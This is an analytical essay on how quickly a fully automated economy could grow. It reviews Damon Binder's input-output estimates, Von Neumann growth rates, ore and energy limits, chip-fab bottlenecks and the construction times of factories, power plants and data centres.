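Fixed costs would probably matter less in a rapidly growing economy, where every plant has a reason to make large additions. The bursts also show that a single plant can expand by more than 20% in a year without ruinous costs. But this is possible partly because most other plants are not expanding at the same time, so machine tool makers have spare capacity.

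When many firms want to expand at the same time, they bid up the price of equipment. Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that a 10% investment tax credit in the United States raised equipment prices by 3.5–7%, so much of the subsidy went to suppliers. The higher price affects a buyer like any other adjustment cost, but for the economy as a whole it is mostly a transfer, because suppliers can use the money to expand. It slows growth only to the extent that suppliers' own building delays and costs keep them from expanding quickly.

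### Why these estimates may not apply to explosive growth

Estimates of adjustment costs vary widely. Many business-cycle models assume that changing the rate of investment is costly, and *Empirical evidence on the Euler equation for investment in the US* (2021) reports that the cost parameter ranges from 1.5 to 14.3 in well-known examples. If the value of installed capital rises temporarily by 1%, investment rises by 0.67% when the parameter is 1.5, but by only 0.07% when it is 14.3.

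Groth and Khan (2010), in *Investment Adjustment Costs*, estimated the same kind of cost for 18 US manufacturing industries between 1949 and 2000 and found it small. A 1% rise in the value of capital raised investment by 15% on average, eight times the largest response in an earlier set of estimates for the whole economy. The estimated response halved when they treated all the industries as one, so part of the gap may come from combining industries that behave differently, but they could not explain the rest.

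All these estimates concern changes in investment, and the models assume that the cost disappears when growth is steady. Suppose instead that all growth in investment is costly. If investment grows 30% a year, it rises by 6.8% every quarter, and the business-cycle models with quadratic costs would imply a loss of only 0.3–3% of investment. Taken literally, these results mean that adjustment costs would hardly slow explosive growth.

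But it applies the estimates far beyond the data behind them. Groth and Khan removed the long-run trend from their data and studied how industries responded to oil shocks and changes in military spending. This is a reasonable way to study recessions, but it provides little evidence about what happens when every industry grows by 30% a year for a decade.

Cost curves that differ greatly at high growth are also hard to tell apart using data from an economy growing at 3%. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that in models with quadratic costs, the extra cost of one more unit of capital is proportional to growth. GATE's default adds 1.5% to the average cost of capital when the stock grows at 0.03 per year and 13% when it grows at 0.262. If the extra cost per unit instead rose with the square of growth, and was also 1.5% at 0.03, it would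 reach 115% at 0.262, more than doubling the cost of capital.

Present estimates may overstate the adjustment costs of explosive growth. They are based largely on unexpected changes in demand, whereas suppliers who expect demand to grow by 30% a year can expand in advance. Some of the costs also come from retraining workers and reorganising their work, which would be cheaper if firms could copy trained AI workers. But the estimates may also understate the costs, because an industry that expands today can draw engineers and steel from industries that are not expanding. It could not do this if all industries expanded at once. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

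Building delays are less ambiguous than adjustment costs, because we can measure how long a plant takes to build, and they probably slow growth more. In an economy with an sA of 0.8, GATE's default adjustment cost alone would reduce growth from 0.80 to 0.61, while a fixed delay of two years alone would reduce it to 0.38. With both, growth is 0.34, or about 41% a year. The adjustment cost has little further effect once the delay has slowed growth, because it depends on how fast the capital stock is growing.

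## How fast could an automated economy copy its capital with today's methods?

Erdil and Besiroglu's figures put the output-capital ratio of an automated economy between 0.29 and 1.5, a range too wide to tell whether growth would be explosive. A better estimate has to cover the whole network of industries that make capital goods and supply each other.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth that such a network of industries can sustain. In his model, which appeared in English in 1945, industries make goods out of other goods and reinvest whatever is left over. He assumed an unlimited supply of labour, which was unrealistic in 1945 but describes full automation well.

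Imagine an economy with two industries, one making steel and the other making machines. Each industry needs one machine for every unit it produces per year. Making a machine also uses up half a unit of steel. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

To make 100 machines a year, the machine industry needs 100 machines and 50 units of steel. The steel industry needs 50 machines to supply that steel. So 150 machines produce 100 new ones a year, and the stock grows at 100/150, or 0.67 per year. If each new machine used one unit of steel instead of half a unit, the steel industry would need 100 machines too, and growth would fall to 0.5. The machine industry would be as productive as before, but a larger share of the machines would be making steel.

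If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth in the first case would fall by 0.10, to 0.57. If instead every machine ran twice as many hours a week and none wore out, growth would double to 1.33.

The economy grows at a rate of 0.67 only if a third of its machines make steel. If half of them made steel, the economy would have more steel than it could use, and its stock of machines would grow at 0.5. If a quarter of them did, growth would also be 0.5, because a third of the machines in the machine industry would stand idle for lack of steel. The Von Neumann growth rate is the rate at the best mix, where all industries can grow at the same rate.

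An economy with hundreds of industries works in the same way. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Per unit of output, the table U gives the inputs that each industry uses up, W the capital that it wears out, and C the capital that it holds. If the economy grows at a rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has to cover inputs, replacements and new capital:

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

The highest possible g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − U − W)⁻¹C, where I is the identity matrix. The product gives the capital each industry's output requires, directly and through its suppliers. In the steel example without wear, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, the number of machines it takes to make one machine a year.

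### Measuring the supply chain

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study how industries depend on each other. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. According to *Input-Output Models in Economics*, the US Air Force used such tables in the Second World War to decide which German factories to bomb, and the most vital factories seem to have been those that made ball bearings.

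The US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers. The latest full set covers 2017. Dividing each of an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of each input used per dollar of output, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used these tables to calculate a Von Neumann growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He combined the recipes of 398 industries with the BEA's figures on the equipment and structures that industries own and how fast these wear out. He also added public roads, water systems and power companies, which private industry depends on, and this raised the capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The calculation excludes houses and consumer goods because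 factories don't need them to make more factories.

### How fast the US economy could copy itself

With free labour and plants running as they do now, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. Adding back depreciation gives an output-capital ratio of roughly 0.7, near the middle of the range from 0.29 to 1.5. The ratio is well above 0.29 mainly because the calculation leaves out houses.

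Most plants could produce more than they do. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could make at full production on their existing shifts, and how much they could make in a national emergency. In the emergency case, plants would run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Free-labour growth rises to 0.77 at full production and 0.85 at emergency use. It would be 1.38 if every machine ran all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between 0.85 and 1.38, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but cutting tools would still wear out.

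The economy would have to build its workers, so labour would not be free. Binder assumes that humanoid robots with $30,000 bodies take over physical work. A robot can work almost around the clock, so one replaces about four full-time employees, and at $30 an hour it pays for itself in six weeks. Machines designed for particular jobs would probably be cheaper.

The robots and the AI systems that replace office workers also need computing power. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the work of about 130 people.

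The table shows the growth rate per year as Binder adds each cost in turn.

| | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus building delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

At emergency use, with all costs and delays, the economy would double in 1.2 years if it reinvested everything.

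Robots and computing have little effect on growth because they are cheap relative to the wages they replace, but much higher costs would change this. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times as much computing, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency use and from 0.56 to 0.33 at current use. These falls of about 40% are significant, although Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Computing needs could also be more than ten times higher, since the top of Carlsmith's range is a hundred times his central estimate. Replying to comments as djbinder, Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, though he expected costs to fall quickly.

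The economy that grows fastest would have a very different mix of output from today's. In Binder's calculation, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Today's economy would need years to change its mix this much.

The delays in the table average one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders spread their spending over a project, an average delay of six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. If the average delay for structures were two years, growth before the extra mining and energy costs would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for equipment.

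In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder gives every industry its own delay, including extra time to get chip plants running properly. This gives growth of 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.63 he gets from two uniform delays. Both figures leave out the extra mining and energy costs. The detailed version assumes no time for permits and the fastest construction yet demonstrated, so it tests whether averaging distorts the result, not whether the delays are realistic.

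Few societies would reinvest all their output. With a standard economic model of saving, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, still slightly above the threshold for explosive growth. His August article instead assumes that people reinvest half of output, and gives a doubling time of 20 months. Part 1 implies about the same doubling time if we leave out delays and more expensive mining. Halving the 0.59 growth rate instead gives a doubling time of 28 months.

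### Ores

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits. Binder models this by raising the amount of capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. Growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.70 if they need twice as much capital, to 0.50 if they need five times as much, and to 0.17 if they need twenty times as much. Most of this effect comes from oil and gas. If only copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times the capital, growth would still be 0.75.

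When the metal content of ore halves, miners have to process twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Copper ore has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to 0.5% today. The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's capital with today's methods would take about another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that the ore would then be about 0.37% copper, and that mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper as they do today. In an economy five times today's size, they would need twice as much as today.

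Copper becomes a more serious problem after that. At 0.59 per year, an economy grows tenfold in just under four years. A tenfold economy would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper at today's rate of use, but geologists estimate that all the copper miners might extract, including from undiscovered deposits, totals 5–6 billion tonnes. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside common rock, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

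Aluminium is far more abundant than copper and could replace much of it, as it already has in most overhead power lines. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron, the most important metal for machinery and buildings, is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer metal and mineral ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings. That seems reasonable for the first two or three doublings, but later ones would depend on substituting one material for another, which his fixed recipes don't include.

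### Oil and electricity

Oil would run short sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can probably recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels, a third of the oil extracted so far, went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the doubling. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2,500–3,500 billion, more than can probably be recovered.

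Natural gas could support a much larger expansion, and coal an even larger one. One reader pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and gas. But burning that much fossil fuel would be disastrous for the climate, so Binder also calculates growth for economies that run entirely on electricity. He assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fossil energy, because electric motors waste less, and that electricity demand rises by 42%. The table shows annual growth at emergency use, before accounting for building delays, using a US government laboratory's cost projections for each technology.

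| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The comparable rate with fossil fuels is 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital. Solar power without storage could not realistically run an economy day and night. A reader objected that four hours of batteries would not last until morning either, and Binder agreed.

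Solar panels slow growth because making them takes energy. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argued that no solar-powered factory can double faster than its panels can gather the energy needed to make more panels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates from the 2017 tables that a solar power industry takes 1.57 years to produce enough electricity to replace itself, counting the electricity its suppliers use. The whole economy therefore can't grow faster than 1/1.57, or 0.64 per year, even if everything except electricity is free. Binder thinks much lighter panels could greatly raise this limit.

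Binder's growth estimate of 0.59 per year does not assume a fully electric economy. He says its allowance for more expensive mining and energy covers the cost of a renewable grid, but that allowance lowers growth only to 0.70 before delays. At 2030 costs, the electric economies grow at 0.45 with batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, also before delays. If delays slow them to a similar degree, they would grow at about 0.40 and 0.44, doubling in 1.6–1.7 years. Binder's August article gives similar doubling times for an electrified economy, closer to two years than to one.

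How much people would have to reinvest for growth to reach 30% a year depends on the power source. Under Binder's main estimate, they would have to reinvest about 40% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. That share would be about 56% with nuclear power and about 63% with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Americans now consume about four-fifths of their output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

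Binder concludes that no combination of resource limits and construction delays can bring his growth rates down to the few percent that most economists expect. That conclusion holds up fairly well. Even the slower electric economies would grow by about 23–26% a year if people reinvested half of their output. That is several times as fast as today's economy grows, though it falls short of explosive growth.

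### Weaknesses of the method

The tables are in dollars and the theory is about physical quantities, but relative prices cancel out as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same good. If the price of steel doubled in the example with two industries, a machine would use twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but each machine in the steel industry would also produce twice as many dollars' worth, so growth would still be 0.67.

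They stop cancelling out when one industry sells very different products, or when accounting practices distort its output. In Ireland, an extreme case, Binder's method gives a growth rate of 1.14 per year, nearly twice the US figure, because multinational companies report profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. Binder argues that the US tables are detailed enough for dollar values to closely track physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This is probably true of steel and electricity, but less so of machinery or business services.

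The capital data are weaker than the data on purchases. They are available for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. They also count capital at its depreciated value. Suppose a factory cost $100 million and still produces as much as when it was new, but the accounts now value it at $67 million. Copying it would cost $100 million. If all capital were like this, growth could be up to a third lower than the tables imply. Real machines lose some of their capacity as they age, so the error is probably smaller, but it still makes Binder's figures too high.

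Assuming fixed recipes probably makes these estimates too low. Companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital relatively cheap, and they would choose differently if robots made labour cheap. Binder finds in Part 3 that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 as US industry replaced workers with machines. But this approach also assumes that a robot can take a person's place without any redesign or loss of output, which nobody has tested across a whole economy.

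The calculation leaves out land and know-how. Ignoring land is reasonable at first, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. It is harder to justify ignoring know-how, because even though copying a design costs almost nothing, a new plant often takes months to reach full output while its staff learn to run it. AI workers could share what they learn with every other plant, though each site would still need its own adjustments.

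Binder says that he wrote the appendices with heavy help from AI and that they are less polished than the main text. This is a reason for caution, because they contain the equations, the data sources and most of the resource estimates. The main text also has at least one error, though it doesn't affect the growth rates. It gives a server's payback time as about a week, but the wages of 130 workers at $70,000 a year would take 17 days to cover the server's $425,000 price. In May 2026 Binder revised his figures for robots and computing to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered his growth estimates.

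### Could chips hold everything back?

Readers pressed hardest on semiconductors. One expected leading-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and doubted that the chip industry could double every year with current technology. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for their long lead times by expanding production.

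A small industry with long construction delays would probably barely slow the economy if builders could start enough plants early. For a rough estimate, suppose chip plants make up 1% of the capital stock and take two years longer to build than other plants. In an economy growing at 0.59 per year, a dollar committed two years earlier costs as much as $3.25 committed now. The effective cost of the capital stock therefore rises by a little over 2%, and growth falls by about the same proportion.

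But this assumes that chip plants need only things the rest of the economy can readily make. Some of their equipment comes from very few suppliers, and if those suppliers can't double their own output in a year, spending more on chip plants won't help. As with German ball bearings, an industry's share of output is a poor guide to how much damage losing it would do. Another reader singled out extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, as hard to make in larger numbers, but thought production of older kinds of chip could grow much more easily.

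Binder admitted that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The capital data could easily hide one because they group chip plants with makers of computers and instruments, which need far less equipment per dollar of output.

Binder's later work leaves the question open. Part 4 estimates that computing has a payback time of 0.028 years, or ten days, which is how long computers must run to do all the computing needed to make more computers. A payback time this short would allow extremely fast growth, but it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can build a lithography machine. Binder also acknowledges in Part 4 that robots and chips have long supply chains and could limit growth more than energy does.

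*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed might not greatly speed up leading-edge chip production over the next decade. Full automation would also include robots that build and run the plants, so the argument applies mainly to the years before full automation. Chips are still the most plausible reason Binder's growth rates could be much too high. If the economy could run on older chips, growth would be closer to his tenfold case, which is slower but still fast.

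### Other estimates

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have obvious problems, growth ranges from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US figure is also 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.57 in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which uses 71 industries, and 0.61 in the detailed tables. More detail raises the rate slightly because averaging industries together hides those that need the least capital. The comparison shows that US industry isn't unusual, but it can't detect errors in the method, and it leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

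Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machine workers to a standard growth model and finds that growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly ten times that, which would mean doubling in about two years. This result is similar in size to Binder's, but the two don't measure the same thing. Hanson's economy saves only part of its output but benefits from ever cheaper computers, whereas Binder's reinvests everything and has no new technology.

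Trammell and Korinek's survey, which Binder cites, supports the form of his result more than the exact number. Input-output tables are one way to measure the output-capital ratio in the survey's simplest model of full automation. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. A commenter on Part 3 also got about a year from a cruder study of a single human-staffed machine shop that copies its own equipment.

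If everything is reinvested, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a growth rate of 1.5 per year, about two and a half times the rate Binder finds when labour is free and machines run for their current hours. Their rate is higher mainly because they assume about sixty times as many workers per dollar of capital, whereas Binder allows longer hours but otherwise keeps the number of workers per machine fixed. A lathe can use three shifts of operators but not sixty, so the true rate is probably between the two.

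All of these estimates assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He thinks that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that input-output tables can't show whether that prediction is right.

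## How long do factories, power plants and chip plants take to build?

Binder's main growth estimate, 0.59 per year, assumes that money spent on a structure becomes productive six months later on average, as it would for a factory that takes a year to build. Many real projects take several years from decision to full output, but construction takes up only part of that time.

To build a new plant, a firm has to design it, get permits, wait for equipment, construct the building and install the machines. Raising production to full output can then take longer than construction did. Adding up the lengths of these stages overstates the total time because they overlap. A sensible firm, for example, orders equipment with long delivery times before it digs the foundations.

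### Typical times for each stage

The table's figures for chip plants are the best documented. Those for power plants, transmission lines and mines are rough ranges, and individual projects often fall outside them.

| Project | Design, permits and grid connection | Wait for the slowest equipment | Construction | Reaching full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | Months to years | Weeks to over a year | 1–2 years | Months |
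| Chip plant, Taiwan | 6 months | 12–18 months | 13 months | 1–2 years |
| Chip plant, United States | 14 months | 12–18 months | 24 months | 1–2 years |
| AI data centre | Up to 4–7 years where the grid is full | 3–4 years | 4 months to 2 years | Weeks to months |
| Solar farm | 1–5 years | About 3 years | 6–18 months | Weeks |
| Gas plant | 1–2 years | Several years | 2–3 years | Months |
| Nuclear plant | Several years | Several years | 5–10 years | 6–12 months |
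| Transmission line | 5 years or more | About 3 years | 1–3 years | Weeks |
| Mine | 10 years or more | A year or more | 2–3 years | A year or more |

The construction time for ordinary factories comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. You On AI Field Guide's *Infrastructure Inertia*, based on the work of the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, gives totals of three to five years for gas plants and seven to ten years for transmission lines, but does not break them down by stage. Crews can usually put up a transmission line in one to three years, so most of the total is spent choosing a route and getting permission to use it.

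The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, while Chinese builders usually need five or six years to build a reactor. Crews often finish a solar farm within a year because it repeats one simple unit thousands of times, which lets them work on many parts of the site at once.

Ignoring building delays, nuclear power supports slightly faster growth in Binder's all-electric economies than solar power with batteries, at 0.50 per year against 0.45. But in an economy growing at 0.4 per year, spreading the spending over a five-year project raises a plant's effective cost to 3.2 times its price, compared with 1.2 times for a one-year project. With delays included, solar power would probably support faster growth than nuclear.

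Mines take longest overall. A company can spend more than a decade exploring a deposit, studying it and getting permission to dig, and then build the mine in two or three years. Changing the law could not remove the need for exploration. But exploration costs little compared with construction, so a fast-growing economy could explore many deposits long before it needed the ore.

### A leading-edge chip plant

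Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip plant, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. Wei was answering a question about a new competitor, and TSMC benefits if competitors believe that there are "no shortcuts", but other sources give similar times. In July, TSMC (2026) gave a figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new manufacturing process, which isn't necessary for a fab that copies an existing one.

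Construction of a chip plant, or fab, starts with the foundations, steel frame and outer walls. Contractors then fit out the clean room, which has to be almost free of dust, and finally connect the machines to power, gas and water (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab takes 30–40 million hours of work and holds about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections. In principle, 8,000 robots working around the clock could supply 35 million hours in six months. But much of the work has to happen in order. For example, the clean room needs a roof before the machines in it can be connected.

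The scarcest machines are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, using mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab, puts their price at about $300 million each. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up in the fab, and customers wait 12–18 months after ordering. The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a year in some places and 65 a quarter in others, but probably means 65 a year, because the paper also describes an increase from 65 to over 200 a year as a breakthrough.

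TSMC's second fab in Arizona still needs much work after its building is finished. Wei said in April 2026 that construction was complete. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines will start moving in during the last quarter of 2026. TSMC plans volume production for the second half of 2027, more than 14 months after Wei's statement, although work on the clean room probably accounts for some of the gap.

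TSMC's production dates can depend on the market as well as on how fast it can build. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company broke ground on December 4, 2026, without giving a public production date. Wei had told investors in July that the Arizona schedule would depend on the market. TSMC plans to move faster in Taiwan, where it is short of capacity for its 3-nanometre chips. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the new fab should start production in the first half of 2028, 15–20 months later, though TSMC may have begun preparing the site before the announcement.

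### From first wafer to good yields

Once the machines work, it takes about three months and thousands of steps to turn a wafer, a disc of silicon, into a batch of chips. Many of the first chips don't work, so engineers have to find out why, adjust the process and run more wafers. A small change in step 50 can cause defects in step 350. The Samsung engineer says that raising the yield, the share of chips that work, has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips.

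AI could speed up the analysis far more than the production runs. If engineers spend a month studying the results of each three-month run, instant analysis would shorten the cycle from four months to three. AI could also learn more from each run by designing better experiments, since fabs can run many in parallel. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace the runs, because no model captures how all the steps affect each other.

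A fab that copies a proven process starts with much higher yields than one introducing a new process. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already used this process in Taiwan for over two years, and that Arizona began with small chips, which have higher yields because each one is less likely to contain a defect. Both points make the comparison weaker evidence of American efficiency, but the first makes it more relevant to an automated economy, which would mostly build copies.

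Copying a plant can still go wrong. TSMC's first American fab, founded in Washington state in 1996, took four years to reach normal operations, and its costs exceeded nearly every estimate. More recently, an outage at an outside gas supplier sent impure gas into its Arizona fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. A new plant depends on suppliers who are also new to the job, as most plants would in an economy that doubled every year or two.

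The Samsung engineer guesses that AI, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14% a year to only about 17–18% over the next two to three years. This estimate depends heavily on ASML's output.

Money spent on a fab is also tied up for less time than the long construction schedule suggests, because firms buy most of the machines late. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, describes a filing for a new campus that budgets $14 billion of the $22.6 billion for tools and equipment, most of it for 2030. If TSMC spends the $14 billion one year before production starts, and the rest an average of two and a half years before, the average dollar is tied up for just over a year and a half. A slow climb to full output would lengthen this.

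### Why Taiwan builds faster

International data on construction times are unusually good for chip plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) examines the construction of 635 fabs between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce lists the average times from groundbreaking to production: 682 days worldwide, 584 in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. By the 2010s the US average had risen to 918 days, compared with 642 in Taiwan and 675 in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

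More recent estimates from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, separate the time before construction from the construction itself. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the figures in months:

| | Before construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
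| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The totals measure time up to what Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* calls handover. Semiconductor Digest says they run to the start of wafer production, but the long gap at TSMC's second Arizona fab suggests that much work usually follows handover.

American fabs take 19 months longer to build than Taiwanese ones. Eleven of those months come during construction, when Taiwanese crews work around the clock and know the job so well that they need far less detailed drawings. American builders would not gain that experience if permits were abolished. The other 8 months come before construction starts. Permits are the usual explanation for the delay, and Patel and colleagues say that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States, while Taiwan sets a maximum time for some approvals.

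Exyte sells a planning service as a remedy for slow construction, so it has a reason to emphasize the delays. VerWey's data support Exyte's comparison of Taiwan and the United States, but not its ranking of Southeast Asia, which has the slowest average in VerWey's study at 781 days. Differences in the age and type of the fabs may explain this disagreement.

Practice probably speeds up construction a lot. American builders completed 55 fabs in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while the Chinese total rose from 14 to 95. Other things also changed, including the size of fabs and the regulations they had to meet, but the pattern suggests that construction times would fall in an economy that repeatedly built the same kinds of plant, especially if AI workers could pass on everything they learned.

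### The fastest projects

Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days in 2019. Binder uses this as the record for large industrial buildings, and it shows that a big factory doesn't have to take years. But the 168 days don't include every stage. Tesla broke ground in January and delivered the first cars at the end of December, so the whole process took closer to a year. A car factory is also mostly a large, simple hall, and Tesla had strong support from the local government.

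Data centres can be faster still. The AI company xAI said it built its first one in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory instead of putting up a new building, and brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. For a new data centre in Abilene, Texas, engineers produced the first steel designs in two weeks so that the mill could start work, and complete fabrication models in under six weeks, according to DPR's *Q1 2026 Market Conditions Report* (2026).

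These cases may be part of a wider pattern. *Data center construction trends*, by the data vendor SynMax, finds that the typical data centre takes five months less to build than older planning models assume, and that the largest campuses take no longer than medium-sized ones. Builders can put up many identical halls at the same time, and modular power equipment arrives largely assembled.

Part of this speed comes from doing slow work elsewhere. The 122 days in Memphis do not include the months spent making the chips or the time it took to build the fab. SynMax also counts only the time after construction begins, although getting electricity is often the main difficulty. The huge amounts of power that AI companies need are arriving much more slowly than their announcements suggested, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

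### Why a backlog is not a build time

A company that orders a large transformer today may wait three or four years for it. *The Duration Mismatch* cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which puts the wait for substation transformers at more than 160 weeks in 2026, up from about 140 in 2023, and analysts at PwC, who put it at up to four years for the largest units. Yet Binder estimates that making a power transformer takes only about three months. Manufacturing would therefore account for less than a tenth of a 160-week wait, and the rest is mostly queueing.

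Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300. A new customer has to wait three years, even if each transformer takes three months to make. If the manufacturer triples its output, the wait falls to one year, but each transformer still takes three months to make.

Binder's calculation of maximum growth already includes the cost of building enough transformer factories to keep up with the rest of the economy. Adding today's queue for transformers as a building delay would count the same shortage twice.

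*Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the three largest gas turbine manufacturers expect to sell about $100 billion worth of turbines over five years, enough for about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity. Their combined capital spending, across all their divisions, is about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid twice the price for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that spending. The data-centre companies could afford this because power generation makes up only about 7% of the cost of a data centre.

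Turbine manufacturers may be reluctant to expand because a factory that opens after the boom could stand idle for years. The resulting queue is due more to doubts about future demand than to any limit on how fast people can make turbines. Even with more money, the queue wouldn't shorten immediately, because a new turbine factory takes time to build. The wait for transformers has grown by about 20 weeks in three years even though buyers are desperate, so supply can lag well behind demand when manufacturers don't expect the growth.

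Chip companies are expanding faster. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years. It is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and is also converting machines from an older process to get more chips sooner. An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, which suggests that even the most specialised supplier can expand within about two years. TSMC said it worked with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion.

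Grid connection delays are harder to classify. *The Duration Mismatch* cites waits of four to seven years in Northern Virginia, Phoenix and Dallas. Some of the delay comes from procedure, which rule changes could shorten, and some comes from a shortage of lines and substations.

### What AI could shorten and what it could not

Binder draws the same distinction in the version of the growth calculation that gives each industry its own delay. It ignores backlogs and permits. It sets each construction time at the fastest that anyone has demonstrated, on the assumption that robots work around the clock and make many parts off-site. It then allows for processes that physics or biology prevents anyone from rushing, such as hardening concrete or curing the lining of a furnace. Some of the assumptions are as follows:

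| Process | Time today | Assumed time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curing factory-made concrete parts | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Growing cells to make drugs | 30–60 days | 30–60 days |
| Growing crops | 60 days | 48 days |
| Processing advanced chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| Making steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Starting up heavy industrial plants | Varies | About a third of today's |

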